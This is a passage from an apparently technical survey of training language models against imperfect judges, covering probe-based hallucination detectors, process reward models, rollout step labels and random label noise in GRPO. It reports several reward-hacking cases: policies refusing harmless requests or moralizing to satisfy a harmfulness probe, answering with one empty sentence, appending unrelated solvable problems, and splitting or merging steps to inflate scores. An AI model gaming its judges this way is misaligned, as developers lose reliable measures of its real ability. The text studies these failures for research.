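- the localization probe marks where a claim begins and ends;
- the classification probe estimates how likely the claim is to be unsupported;
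- the retraction probe grades retractions;
- the correction probe grades corrections.

The localization and classification probes together form the detector. During training, the policy writes new answers, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes them, and the detector flags every claim that scores at least 0.7. The policy writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. The retraction and correction probes score these, again from the frozen copy's activations, and training favours the responses that score above the group's average. A prompted Gemma judge also checks whether a response is readable and specific.

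A good correction earns up to 0.95 and a good retraction only about 0.6, because retracting is easier. Even so, after 60 steps the policy correctly retracted about half of the errors that the detector caught and fixed fewer than 3 percent. An adjustable penalty on retractions then pushed it towards a target of 60 percent corrections, and by the end of training it fixed 17 percent of those errors and correctly retracted 36 percent.

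### Where errors enter the chain

Suppose the policy writes that Ada Lovelace died in Paris. If Gemini tended to accept false claims of this kind, the classification probe has probably learned to accept them too. If the detector misses the claim, the policy never has to respond to it, so training doesn't correct the error. If the policy changes "Paris" to "Bath", which is also wrong, the correction probe may accept the change, and training then reinforces the error.

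Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, who created LongFact++, measured the errors of a similar grader, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). The grader found 81 percent of the errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, a grader with those rates flags about 160 false claims and about 130 true ones. Gemini's labels may be more accurate because of the double check. Prasad and colleagues inspected more than 500 examples by hand but report no error rate.

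Gemini's isolated mistakes should matter little, since a small probe trained on millions of labels can't memorise them. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If Gemini often rejects true claims about obscure people because its searches find nothing, and Gemma's activations reflect how familiar a person is, the probe could learn to treat obscurity as a sign that a claim is false. A second check wouldn't prevent this, as with ANAH-v2's votes.

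### What the detector misses

On validation data, the classification probe had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.94, meaning it gave a randomly chosen unsupported claim a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one about 94% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector in use needs one, so its precision and recall at that threshold matter. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags. On the trained policy's own text, including its corrections, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.56. The detector therefore had a false acceptance rate of 44 percent, but its false rejection rate was only about 2 percent because it wrongly flagged few of the many true claims. Erring toward acceptance is probably safer when hallucinations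 are rare, judging by Li and colleagues' experiment with deliberately wrong labels.

The figures 0.94 and 0.56 measure different things, so the drop between them looks worse than it is. The threshold of 0.7 was not tuned, and in use the classification probe gets its claims from the localization probe instead of from Gemini. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes for harmful requests. Those probes kept their AUC when moved from a base model to its successors, but a threshold set on one dataset didn't suit another.

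The detector worked almost as well after the policy was trained. Without corrections in the text, it caught 62 percent of the original model's unsupported claims and 61 percent of the trained policy's. But the policy improved less on the errors that the detector misses. Caught errors fell by 12 percent, from 10.9 to 9.6 per answer, and missed errors by 7 percent, from 6.6 to 6.2. This gap appears in all three training runs, so the detector's failure to catch some errors seems to have a mild effect on the policy. The gap may also arise because training made some errors harder to detect, since the detector was reading the trained policy's activations in this test.

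True claims that the detector wrongly flags are much rarer, at about 1.3 per answer, but training made the policy handle them worse. The original model stood by 29 to 43 percent of these claims, depending on the run, while the trained policy stood by almost none. This happened because the policy was rewarded only for retractions and corrections. The probes that grade them had also learned only from responses to claims that Gemini had rejected, so their training data contained no examples of a true claim being wrongly withdrawn.

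In one answer, the policy was describing *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, when it inserted a retraction, writing that it knew of no such case. For the rest of the answer, it alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written. About 3 percent of answers with inserted corrections broke down in this way.

### What the 58 percent consists of

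The headline result is a 58 percent reduction in hallucinations. It belongs to a system in which the detector runs while the policy writes, the policy drafts 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the reward probes help pick the one that goes into the text. Averages over the three runs show where the reduction comes from:

| What is counted | Unsupported claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
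| Original Gemma | 17.5 | none |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy with corrections placed in its text | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, minus errors resolved and plus true claims spoiled | 7.4 | 58% |

The policy itself contributes 10 points. Another 35 come from placing corrections in the text, after which the policy writes fewer false claims. Later sentences don't build on the corrected error, and the example of a correction may also make the policy more careful. Much of this effect needs no training. *Features as Rewards*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where Prasad and colleagues did the work, reports that corrections in the untrained model's text give a 24.9 percent reduction. With the corrections' own effect included, the untrained model and the detector together reach about 31 percent.

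The remaining 13 points come directly from the corrections, which resolve 3.1 errors per answer and spoil 0.9 true claims. The policy resolves most of these errors by retracting the claim. Since the detector catches 56 percent of errors and the policy fixes 22 percent of those, the policy supplies the correct fact for only about one error in eight.

Without the detector, the trained policy would give only the 10 percent reduction. That reduction is a side effect, because training rewarded the responses to flagged claims, not the original answers. Seeing examples of corrections doesn't seem to be enough to produce it. When Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma directly on the examples used to train the reward probes, its unaided hallucination rate didn't improve, though they evaluated only one such run. The policy mainly learned to respond to flags, and its rate of successful responses on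 a single try rose from 17 to 52 percent.

The trained policy's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it didn't improve by making fewer claims, as Mask-DPO's policy did on biographies. In a blind test, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer in 50.9 percent of 999 pairs, which makes a serious loss of quality unlikely. But Gemini's instructions included accuracy as a consideration, so the near-tie suggests that a 10 percent drop in hallucinations is hard to notice when comparing whole answers.

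Gemini made all these measurements and also labelled the probes' training data. If it consistently rejects some kind of true claim, the probes learn to flag such claims, the policy learns to withdraw them, and the evaluation counts the withdrawals as successes. Unlike Mask-DPO's results, these include no comparison with a second evaluator.

### Probes compared with written verdicts

A model can judge better through a probe than through its own written verdicts. Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 responses from the untrained model for each flagged claim and selected one using either the reward probes or scores from 1 to 10 written by Gemma. The probes' choices succeeded 34 percent of the time and Gemma's 22 percent. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probes were trained on Gemini's grades, while Gemma wrote its scores without that training.

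In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained a policy on Gemma's written scores, and it hallucinated more than before. They blame Gemma's poor ability to tell good responses from bad ones. The experiment was too expensive to repeat with the final method, so there is no direct comparison of the two rewards.

### Can the policy satisfy the probe alone?

A policy trained on a probe might learn to score well on the probe without getting its facts right. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes this as a central concern and an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Training could change the policy's activations so that the probe no longer flags false claims, or it could teach the policy to write text that the probe scores too highly.

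Prasad and colleagues reply that their reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model. Training can change that copy's activations only by changing the text it processes. The reward probes also picked equally good responses when they read the trained policy's activations, which suggests that training had left the relevant activations largely intact. They acknowledge that this might not hold after further training.

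Later work supports freezing as a way to protect the activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead let training change the activations that the probe read. Models soon satisfied a fixed probe while still giving harmful answers. Continually updating the probes did reduce harmful answers, often by leading the model to reinterpret the request, as when one model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

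*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on harmful requests. When training could adjust the activations directly, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. With rewards computed on a frozen copy, the AUC stayed at about 0.84, and an independent harmfulness score for the answers fell from about 0.7 to 0.01.

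Even with the copy frozen, the policy exploited the reward through its text. It refused 14 to 20 percent of harmless requests, and with longer training its answers became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scores as harmless. The probe supplied the entire reward in that experiment. Prasad and colleagues' method also checks that responses are readable and specific, which should block the crudest versions of this exploitation, but a specific, well-written and false correction would pass those checks.

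*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested probe rewards against an outcome that the probe couldn't influence. The policy writes programming puzzles. A puzzle counts as useful if a smaller model solves it in one to three of eight attempts. A probe on a frozen copy predicts usefulness and supplies the reward, with one label for the whole puzzle. The probe was weak. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on useful and useless puzzles) was 0.65, which corresponds to a J of 0.30. Yet the share of new puzzles that were useful, based on the smaller model's actual attempts, doubled from 10 to 20 percent.

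Training on the smaller model's actual results reached only 14 percent. One plausible reason is that the probe gives every valid puzzle a graded score, while eight attempts give only a noisy yes or no. Training on the probe's reward made the puzzles less varied, though. The share on the most common topic rose from 32 to 74 percent, and the trained policy wrote mostly about sorting order. Rewarding the lower of two probes' scores brought this down only to 69 percent and reduced the share of useful puzzles to 17 percent. The measure of usefulness doesn't penalise this repetition, because it scores each puzzle on its own.

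## Policies trained against judges of reasoning steps

When a policy solves a mathematics problem, the natural segment to label is a step of reasoning. A program can check the final answer, but that check doesn't show which step failed or whether a right answer came from bad reasoning. A process reward model is a judge that scores every step. Training one requires step labels, which people produce slowly. PRM800K, the best-known collection of human step labels, has about 800,000 labels but covers only 12,000 problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, puts the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20 percent.

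### Labelling steps by finishing the solution

Monte Carlo estimation is the usual way to label reasoning steps without human annotators. A model called the completer takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it several times, usually eight. A program then compares the final answers of these continuations, called rollouts, with the known answer. If $m$ of the $k$ rollouts end in the right answer, the step's soft label is $m/k$. With hard labels, the step passes if at least one rollout succeeds.

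Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, discuss a problem that asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. In slightly shortened form, the solution they examine runs:

1. 10101 = 3 × 3367.
2. 3367 = 7 × 481.
3. 481 is prime, so it is the largest prime factor.
4. The sum is 3 + 481 = 484.

Step 3 is false, because 481 = 13 × 37. The right answer is 3 + 37 = 40.

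Suppose the completer continues eight times from step 3, which is false. Seven times it adds 3 and 481, but once it rechecks 481, finds its factors and answers 40. That one correct answer is enough for step 3 to pass. Now suppose a weaker completer continues eight times from step 2, which is correct, but treats 481 as prime each time. All eight answers are wrong, so step 2 fails.

False acceptances and false rejections can both be common. A completer that repairs an error in step 3 in one attempt out of five will pass the step 83 percent of the time, because the chance that all eight attempts fail to repair it is only $0.8^8$, or 17 percent. If a completer succeeds from a correct step just 5 percent of the time, as it might on a hard problem, it will reject that step 66 percent of the time. Running more attempts reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances.

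Requiring more successes before labelling a step correct passes fewer repaired errors but fails more correct steps on hard problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried thresholds from one success in eight to seven in eight, and the resulting judge got worse as the threshold rose. On their data, failing those correct steps evidently did more harm than passing some repaired errors.

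### How often the labels are wrong

Xie and colleagues found that rollout labels matched human ones on 61 to 67 percent of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the solution. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) traced the pattern of errors in such labels to the completer's own ability. They used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step. Labels that put the first error too early were concentrated on questions the completer could rarely solve unaided. With the stronger completers, labels that put it too late were concentrated on questions those models usually solved, because they could recover from someone else's mistake.

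A judge trained on such labels reproduces the pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained one judge on rollout labels and another on labels that a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave to the same 860,000 solutions. They trained a third on PRM800K's human labels, which cover fewer solutions. The F1 score in ProcessBench combines how often a judge finds the first error in a flawed solution with how often it flags nothing in a correct one.

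| Source of the step labels | F1, all problems | First error found, olympiad problems | Correct solutions left unflagged, olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Language model | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| People | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The judge trained on rollouts wrongly reported an error in 59 percent of correct solutions to olympiad problems, but in only 9 percent of correct solutions to grade-school problems. Rollout labels would produce this difference if they rejected correct steps on problems the completer can't finish. But rollout labels don't always make a judge reject too many correct solutions. A judge trained on Math-Shepherd, an older public set of rollout labels, accepted 94 percent of correct olympiad solutions and found the first error in only 7 percent of flawed ones.

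Zhang and colleagues cleaned the labels by keeping a solution only if the labels from rollouts and from the language model placed the first error at the same step. About 40 percent of the solutions survived, and a judge trained on them did about as well as one trained on the language model's labels for the full set. They used the same filter to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a public judge with an F1 of 73.5. The filter can't remove mistakes that appear in both sets of labels.

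Ding and colleagues used only questions that the completer solves fairly often. They also divided each step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole question, so that a correct step isn't marked down because the question is hard. Their judge reached 59.1.

Xie and colleagues had a language model read the successful continuations and discard any that explicitly corrected the step being labelled. This raised their judge's F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. They then let the judge rescore its own training data and replaced the labels it strongly disagreed with, which raised the F1 to 57.4. The first judge scored the false claim that 481 is prime at 88.9 out of 100, and the last scored it at 35.8. As with ANAH-v2's self-labelled data, an error that the judge has learned thoroughly would survive this rescoring. Xie and colleagues didn't use their judge to train a policy. A judge's good score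 on solutions that other models wrote earlier is a poor guide to what happens when a policy is trained against it.

### Training on a step judge alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a step judge's scores as the only reward. Each policy started as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained with GRPO on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The researchers tracked how many final answers were correct but did not reward correctness.

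GRPO needed one number per solution here, so the step scores had to be combined. One judge, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed. Its score for the last step was used, because that estimate already takes the earlier steps into account. The other, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is meant to detect the first error. Its lowest score was used, because a solution with one wrong step is wrong however good the other steps are.

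| | Skywork judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on ProcessBench | 36.4 | 73.5 |
| Reward for a solution | Score of the last step | Lowest score of any step |
| Reward during training | From about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Up to 1.0 within 100 updates |
| Accuracy on the training problems | Peaked at 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy came to write | Elaborate, flawed solutions | One opening sentence |

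The ProcessBench scores are Zhang and colleagues' measurements. The judge with twice the F1 produced the policy with no right answers at all.

With the Qwen judge, the policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence scores high because it contains no mistake. The reward is the score of the lowest-scoring step, so this one-step answer earns a high reward, and adding a step can reduce that reward but never increase it. A policy this weak at mathematics therefore gets the most reward by making no mathematical claims.

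The judge labelled correctly, because its task was to find wrong steps and there were none. The fault lies in the criterion, which doesn't require progress towards an answer, much as Mask-DPO's score counted sentences without facts as correct. In an earlier test in the same paper, Tiwari and colleagues removed the question from the judge's input and left only the solution. The judge's score fell by just 0.07 on average, which suggests that it hardly used the question and so was unlikely to notice when a response didn't answer it.

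The Skywork judge made false acceptances. Its score is supposed to estimate the chance of success, but it averaged more than 0.8 on solutions that were almost always wrong. Only the last score counted, so a bad step in the middle carried no penalty unless it lowered that final score. The policy could therefore write long solutions safely, and a long solution has more room for whatever raises the judge's score.

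The combining rule helps explain both failures, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, since the two judges also differ in size and in what they were trained to predict. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) suggests that the rule isn't decisive. It used the same starting policy and Qwen judge on easier problems and multiplied the step scores, which also makes every extra step risk lowering the reward. Yet the policy didn't shrink its answers to a single sentence. Among its wrong answers, those with high rewards were generally longer and had more steps than those with low rewards.

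### How much of the reward was style

A policy might earn more reward because its reasoning has improved, even if its final answers are still wrong. To test this for the Skywork judge, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which it hadn't seen in training, and changed the wording but not the mathematics. If the judge was rewarding the reasoning, the scores should have stayed the same.

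The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's 0.641, a gain of 0.395. After rephrasing, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.472, a drop of 0.169. Dividing the drop by the gain gives

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

so 43 percent of the gain depended on wording. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered the score of a larger Skywork judge by only 0.02 on average. The judge's sensitivity to style was thus nearly invisible until a policy had trained against it.

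The other 57 percent of the gain, which Tiwari and colleagues call the content component, survived rephrasing but doesn't measure better reasoning. Rephrasing leaves the number of steps, their order and the general approach unchanged, and a policy can exploit those too. Accuracy was near zero, so there is little sign that the surviving gain came from sounder mathematics. The 43 percent is also a rough figure, because no control measured how much rephrasing would lower the untrained policy's scores.

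These experiments used a very small policy on very hard problems. An accuracy of 3 to 4 percent is about one AIME problem in thirty. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the same model on true answers to easier problems, it still solved none of the 2024 AIME problems. A policy that almost never writes a correct solution has few ways to earn reward except by exploiting the judge, so it could learn little else. The results show that ordinary training finds these weaknesses without anyone looking for them, but not what happens when the policy could also increase its reward by getting better at mathematics.

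### A step judge that did better than true answers

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a more capable policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and took more care over the judge. They had a 32-billion-parameter model check 64,000 solutions to 8,000 problems, 16 times each, without seeing the right answer, and they labelled each step by majority vote. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the votes. The majority vote matched their labels on 89 percent of these steps, compared with 76 percent for a single check.

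Showing the checker the right answer worked better than a single unaided check, but judges trained on the majority votes did better still. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker that knows the answer tends to excuse flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and to fault sound steps in solutions that don't. Rollout labels have the same weakness, because they also depend on what comes after a step.

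The two judges trained on the vote labels each have 14 billion parameters. One gives a verdict on each step, and the other writes out its reasons before each verdict. Both end with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, which was the reward.

| Training of the 7B policy | Average accuracy on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5% |
| True answers as reward | 43.9% |
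| Judge without reasons | 44.1% |
| Judge with reasons | 47.4% |

Some of these tests are very small. On each of the two AIME exams, the policy trained with the judge with reasons beat the one trained with true answers by only one problem. But when the researchers averaged over 16 attempts per problem, it led on all six tests, with an overall accuracy of about 45 percent against 41 percent. Training with coin-flip rewards produced no improvement, so the gain depends on the judge's verdicts.

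Rahman and colleagues credit the written reasons for the better result. A reward based on known correct answers also accepts every solution that reaches the right number by luck or bad reasoning, while a judge that reads the steps can reject some of these. The judge was twice the size of the policy and had learned from an even larger model, so the policy wasn't learning from its equal. The judge examined every step and had been improved by the step labels, but the policy received only one reward per solution.

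The judge without reasons scored slightly higher on ProcessBench, with an F1 of 67.5 against 65.7, but was less useful as a reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly surprising result. Its step judge was built without human labels or known answers, from a language model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect", represented by plus and minus signs after each step. Policies learned to exploit this judge, but less often and less severely than a judge trained on human step labels for the same solutions, which they exploited quickly. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the policy, using the unsupervised judge as the reward gave 4 percent higher accuracy than using true answers.

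### Splitting and merging steps

Before the ScalePRM judges worked as rewards, Rahman and colleagues had to block an exploit. The policy would attempt the problem, get it wrong, and then append a different problem that it could solve. In one example, it answered 2.5 to a question about walking speeds, where the right answer was 204, and then multiplied a small matrix by −½. The judge gave this response full marks. Training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The researchers then rewarded only responses with exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

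They also tried to pass the step labels on to the policy, and each method created an incentive to change how the solution was divided. One reward combined the share of steps that passed with the final verdict $y$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{\text{steps passed}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \cdot y$$

A wrong solution with three good steps and one bad one gets a reward of 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.30. If the policy splits the three good steps into nineteen smaller ones, the reward rises to 0.38 although the error remains, and this works even if every label is correct. The policy learned to do this. On one problem, its solution had 19 steps after 80 training updates and 39 after 270, with simple conversions broken into several lines.

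A second method, taken from earlier work, gave each step a reward of +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, and credited each token with the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later steps. In a correct ten-step solution, each token in the first step receives 1 before normalisation, while each token in the last step receives 0.1. If the policy writes the same solution as one step, every token receives 1. The policy learned to merge its steps in this way, and the judge usually marked the merged step correct on the basis of its first part alone.

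The best of these methods, selective advantage, resembles the mask in Mask-DPO. Training reinforces only the passed steps of solutions that score above the group's average, and suppresses only the failed steps of those that score below it. On three of the tests, this method reached 44.0 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for the final verdict alone and 38 percent for true answers. This is the study's clearest evidence that passing step labels to the policy can help. Without a penalty on extra steps, however, the policy again wrote increasingly long solutions. This time the labels got worse, because the judge missed more errors as solutions grew. With few steps marked as wrong, the method had little basis for choosing between steps.

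Masking protected against some wrong labels when the judge labeled sentences, but there the definition of a sentence was fixed. A policy that decides where its own reasoning steps begin and end has some control over how many labels it receives and how much each one counts.

### Consulting the judge only when every attempt fails

Agrawal and colleagues limit the judge's influence by using it only where true answers provide no training signal. Their method, VeriGate, has the policy attempt each problem eight times. If some attempts are right and others wrong, training uses only the true answers. If all eight are wrong, GRPO would learn nothing from the true answers, so training uses the step judge instead. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 46 percent of problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

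VeriGate then credits each step with its own score and all later ones, as *DeepSeekMath*'s version for reasoning steps does, but normalises the sums instead of the individual scores. Suppose all eight attempts at the 10101 problem are the four-step solution above, and the judge correctly scores the steps 1, 1, 0 and 0. The sums are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.5, +0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. Training reinforces the two correct factorisations and discourages the claim that 481 is prime, although no attempt found the right answer.

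The sums are also biased towards early steps. If the judge wrongly passed all four steps, the sums would be 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the advantages roughly +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training would still discourage step 3, but only because it comes late. In another solution, it could discourage a correct late step for the same reason.

| Reward for the 1.5B policy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
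| True answers only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Judge only, one score per solution | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Judge only, credit for each step | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| True answers, then one judge score per solution | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

When a policy was trained using only the judge, with a single score per solution, its accuracy on the grade-school problems in GSM8K fell to less than half that of a policy trained on true answers. Crediting each step separately prevented most of this loss. Using the judge only on problems where no attempt had succeeded prevented nearly all of it, even with a single score per solution.

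The headline improvement of about 20 percent over true answers is an average of relative gains. Average accuracy over all six tests rose by only 3 percentage points, from 24.8 to 27.8 percent, and AMC accounts for more than two thirds of the difference.

A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the judge alone was nearly as accurate as one trained with true answers, scoring 92.0 against 92.3 percent on GSM8K and 61.0 against 61.7 percent on MATH-500. A policy that already solves most problems may gain more reward from solving them than from exploiting the judge. But training adjusted only a small set of added weights in the larger policy, while it changed the whole of the smaller one. This difference alone could have limited how far the larger policy drifted towards what the judge rewarded.

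Agrawal and colleagues also prove that VeriGate's advantages don't change if some habit of the policy turns every summed score $c$ for a problem into $ac + b$, with $a$ positive. Subtracting the mean cancels $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $a$. This protects against a habit that every attempt already shares. The proof doesn't cover the earlier stage, when an exploit spreads because the attempts that use it score higher than those that don't. GRPO's ordinary normalisation gives the same protection to whole-solution scores, so the property can't explain much of VeriGate's better performance.

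A check with a second judge is more informative. On the hardest problems, the policy trained on a single judge's scores averaged 0.51 from the Qwen judge used to train it but only 0.03 from a Math-Shepherd judge. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 from the Qwen judge and 0.14 from the Math-Shepherd judge. The first policy had plainly learned to score well with one particular judge, and VeriGate's had done so much less. Yet both policies answered fewer than 2 percent of those problems correctly. The Math-Shepherd judge is also weak, with an F1 of 31.5 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so the higher score it gave VeriGate's policy is only modest evidence of better reasoning.

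VeriGate uses the judge on the problems where judges are least accurate. The Qwen judge finds the first error in 72 percent of flawed grade-school solutions and in 56 percent of flawed olympiad ones. An imperfect judge can still be much better than no signal. Agrawal and colleagues trained the small policy only on MATH problems that it still failed in every attempt after a first round of training. It reached 20 percent on MATH-500 with true answers, 35 percent with VeriGate and 36 percent with single judge scores. VeriGate also stops using the judge on a problem once one of the eight attempts succeeds, so an exploit can keep growing only on problems the policy never solves.

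Another option is to phase out the judge during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of agents that edit videos, added a step judge's score to a reward for the finished result. When the judge's weight stayed fixed, the step score kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the result fell. The agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final edit. Reducing the judge's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem, and the agents continued to reason at length and review their work after the judge's score stopped counting.

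## Random label errors at known rates

Policies could exploit the step judges because the judges' mistakes followed patterns. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is good, so a policy can't make a bad response more likely to be accepted by wording it differently. We can calculate the effect of random errors from the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

### From error rates to expected reward

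Let $r^*$ be 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, and let the reward $r$ be 1 if the judge passes the response and 0 if it doesn't. With a false acceptance rate $a$ and a false rejection rate $b$, a bad response earns $a$ on average and a good one earns $1-b$. One formula covers both cases:

$$E[r] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r^* = a + J\,r^*$$

Suppose the judge passes 20 percent of bad responses and fails 10 percent of good ones. A bad response then earns 0.2 on average and a good one 0.9. The gap between them, J, has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, but the good response still ranks higher. The policy's average reward is 0.2 plus 0.7 times its share of good responses, so maximising the reward also maximises that share.

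If both error rates are 50 percent, J is 0, good and bad responses receive the same average reward, and the verdicts carry no information about quality. If the judge passes 60 percent of bad responses and fails 50 percent of good ones, J is −0.1 and training favours the bad ones.

GRPO's normalisation removes the constant $a$. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of good responses over bad ones is then $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. In a large group where half the responses are good, this gap is 2 with a perfect judge and 1.41 with the judge above, or 70 percent as large. The gap falls to 47 percent of the perfect judge's when one response in ten is good, and to 17 percent when one in a hundred is. The same random errors therefore slow learning most on the hardest problems, where few responses are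 good.

### Where the argument needs help

The result that random errors only slow learning assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. It also assumes that the policy sometimes writes a good response, because otherwise training has nothing to reinforce.

With a drift penalty, random errors change where training ends. Without errors, training maximises the policy's share of good responses minus $\beta$ times a measure of drift. Random errors multiply the first term by J and leave the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to raising $\beta$ to $\beta/J$. With the example judge, the penalty is in effect 43 percent stronger. If the reference model writes good responses half the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy writes them 88 percent of the time under a perfect judge but 80 percent under the example judge, and more training can't close that gap. Rad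 and colleagues derive a similar equilibrium for GRPO.

With a fixed training budget, slower learning produces a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that used a fixed number of passes through the data and a drift penalty. Independent random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that drop came from the setup, which left out clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

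### Experiments that flip verdicts on purpose

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python problems, treating unit test results as the correct labels and flipping them at chosen rates. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO for two passes through about 10,000 problems, without a drift penalty, and ran each condition five times.

| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | New problems solved | Change from start, in points |
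|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

Training with the judge whose error rates were 20 and 10 percent produced 73 percent of the improvement that training with true verdicts did. Training with the slightly misleading judge in the last row removed almost all of the policy's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may have written overlong answers, which automatically scored zero and so lowered J further. Two passes are too few to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

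The two judges with a J of 0.3 did not do equally well, because false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. In the long run, the theory predicts that false rejections do more harm. The share of bad responses eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time if the judge never rejects a good response, but only in inverse proportion to training time if it sometimes does.

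The starting accuracy probably explains the difference. The policy began by solving 12.8 percent of problems, so most verdicts were on wrong programs, the only ones that can be falsely accepted. If every problem had that success rate, the average advantage gap in groups of eight would be about 0.75 with the false rejections and 0.60 with the false acceptances. The false rejections leave the smaller gap once more than half of the programs are correct.

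So the error that affects the more common kind of response does more harm. Li and colleagues' experiment with labels on tokens fits this too. J was 0.8 in both conditions, but hallucinated tokens were rare and false rejections did far more harm. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), an earlier study of agents guided by models that compare images with text, used environments where success was rare and found a larger drop from false acceptances.

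Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied which verdicts were wrong together. Their policies wrote 16 programs for each of 374 simple Python problems, and each program's reward was the share of the problem's three unit tests it passed. The table shows the best average reward on new problems for each way of flipping 10 percent of the verdicts.

| Verdicts flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
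|---|---|---|
| None flipped | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests on all 16 programs | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test on all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests on one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each verdict separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Label flips that affected all 16 programs at once did little damage. For Qwen3 8B, the average loss late in training was under 1 point at flip rates up to 20 percent and about 2 points at 30 percent. Because there were few runs, the true loss at 20 percent could be nearly 3 points. Independent flips of 10 percent, on single programs or single tests, led to losses of 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these conditions had only one or two runs.

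Flipping every label in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens 10 percent of the time, the average update is still 80 percent of the correct one. If all 16 programs are correct, they still tie after the flip, so their advantages stay at zero. Independent flips break such ties. At a rate of 10 percent per program, at least one of the 16 correct programs is marked wrong 81 percent of the time, and if only one is, its advantage is about −3.9. These updates cancel out in the long run, but a policy that already solves most problems gets many of them, which could account for the loss.

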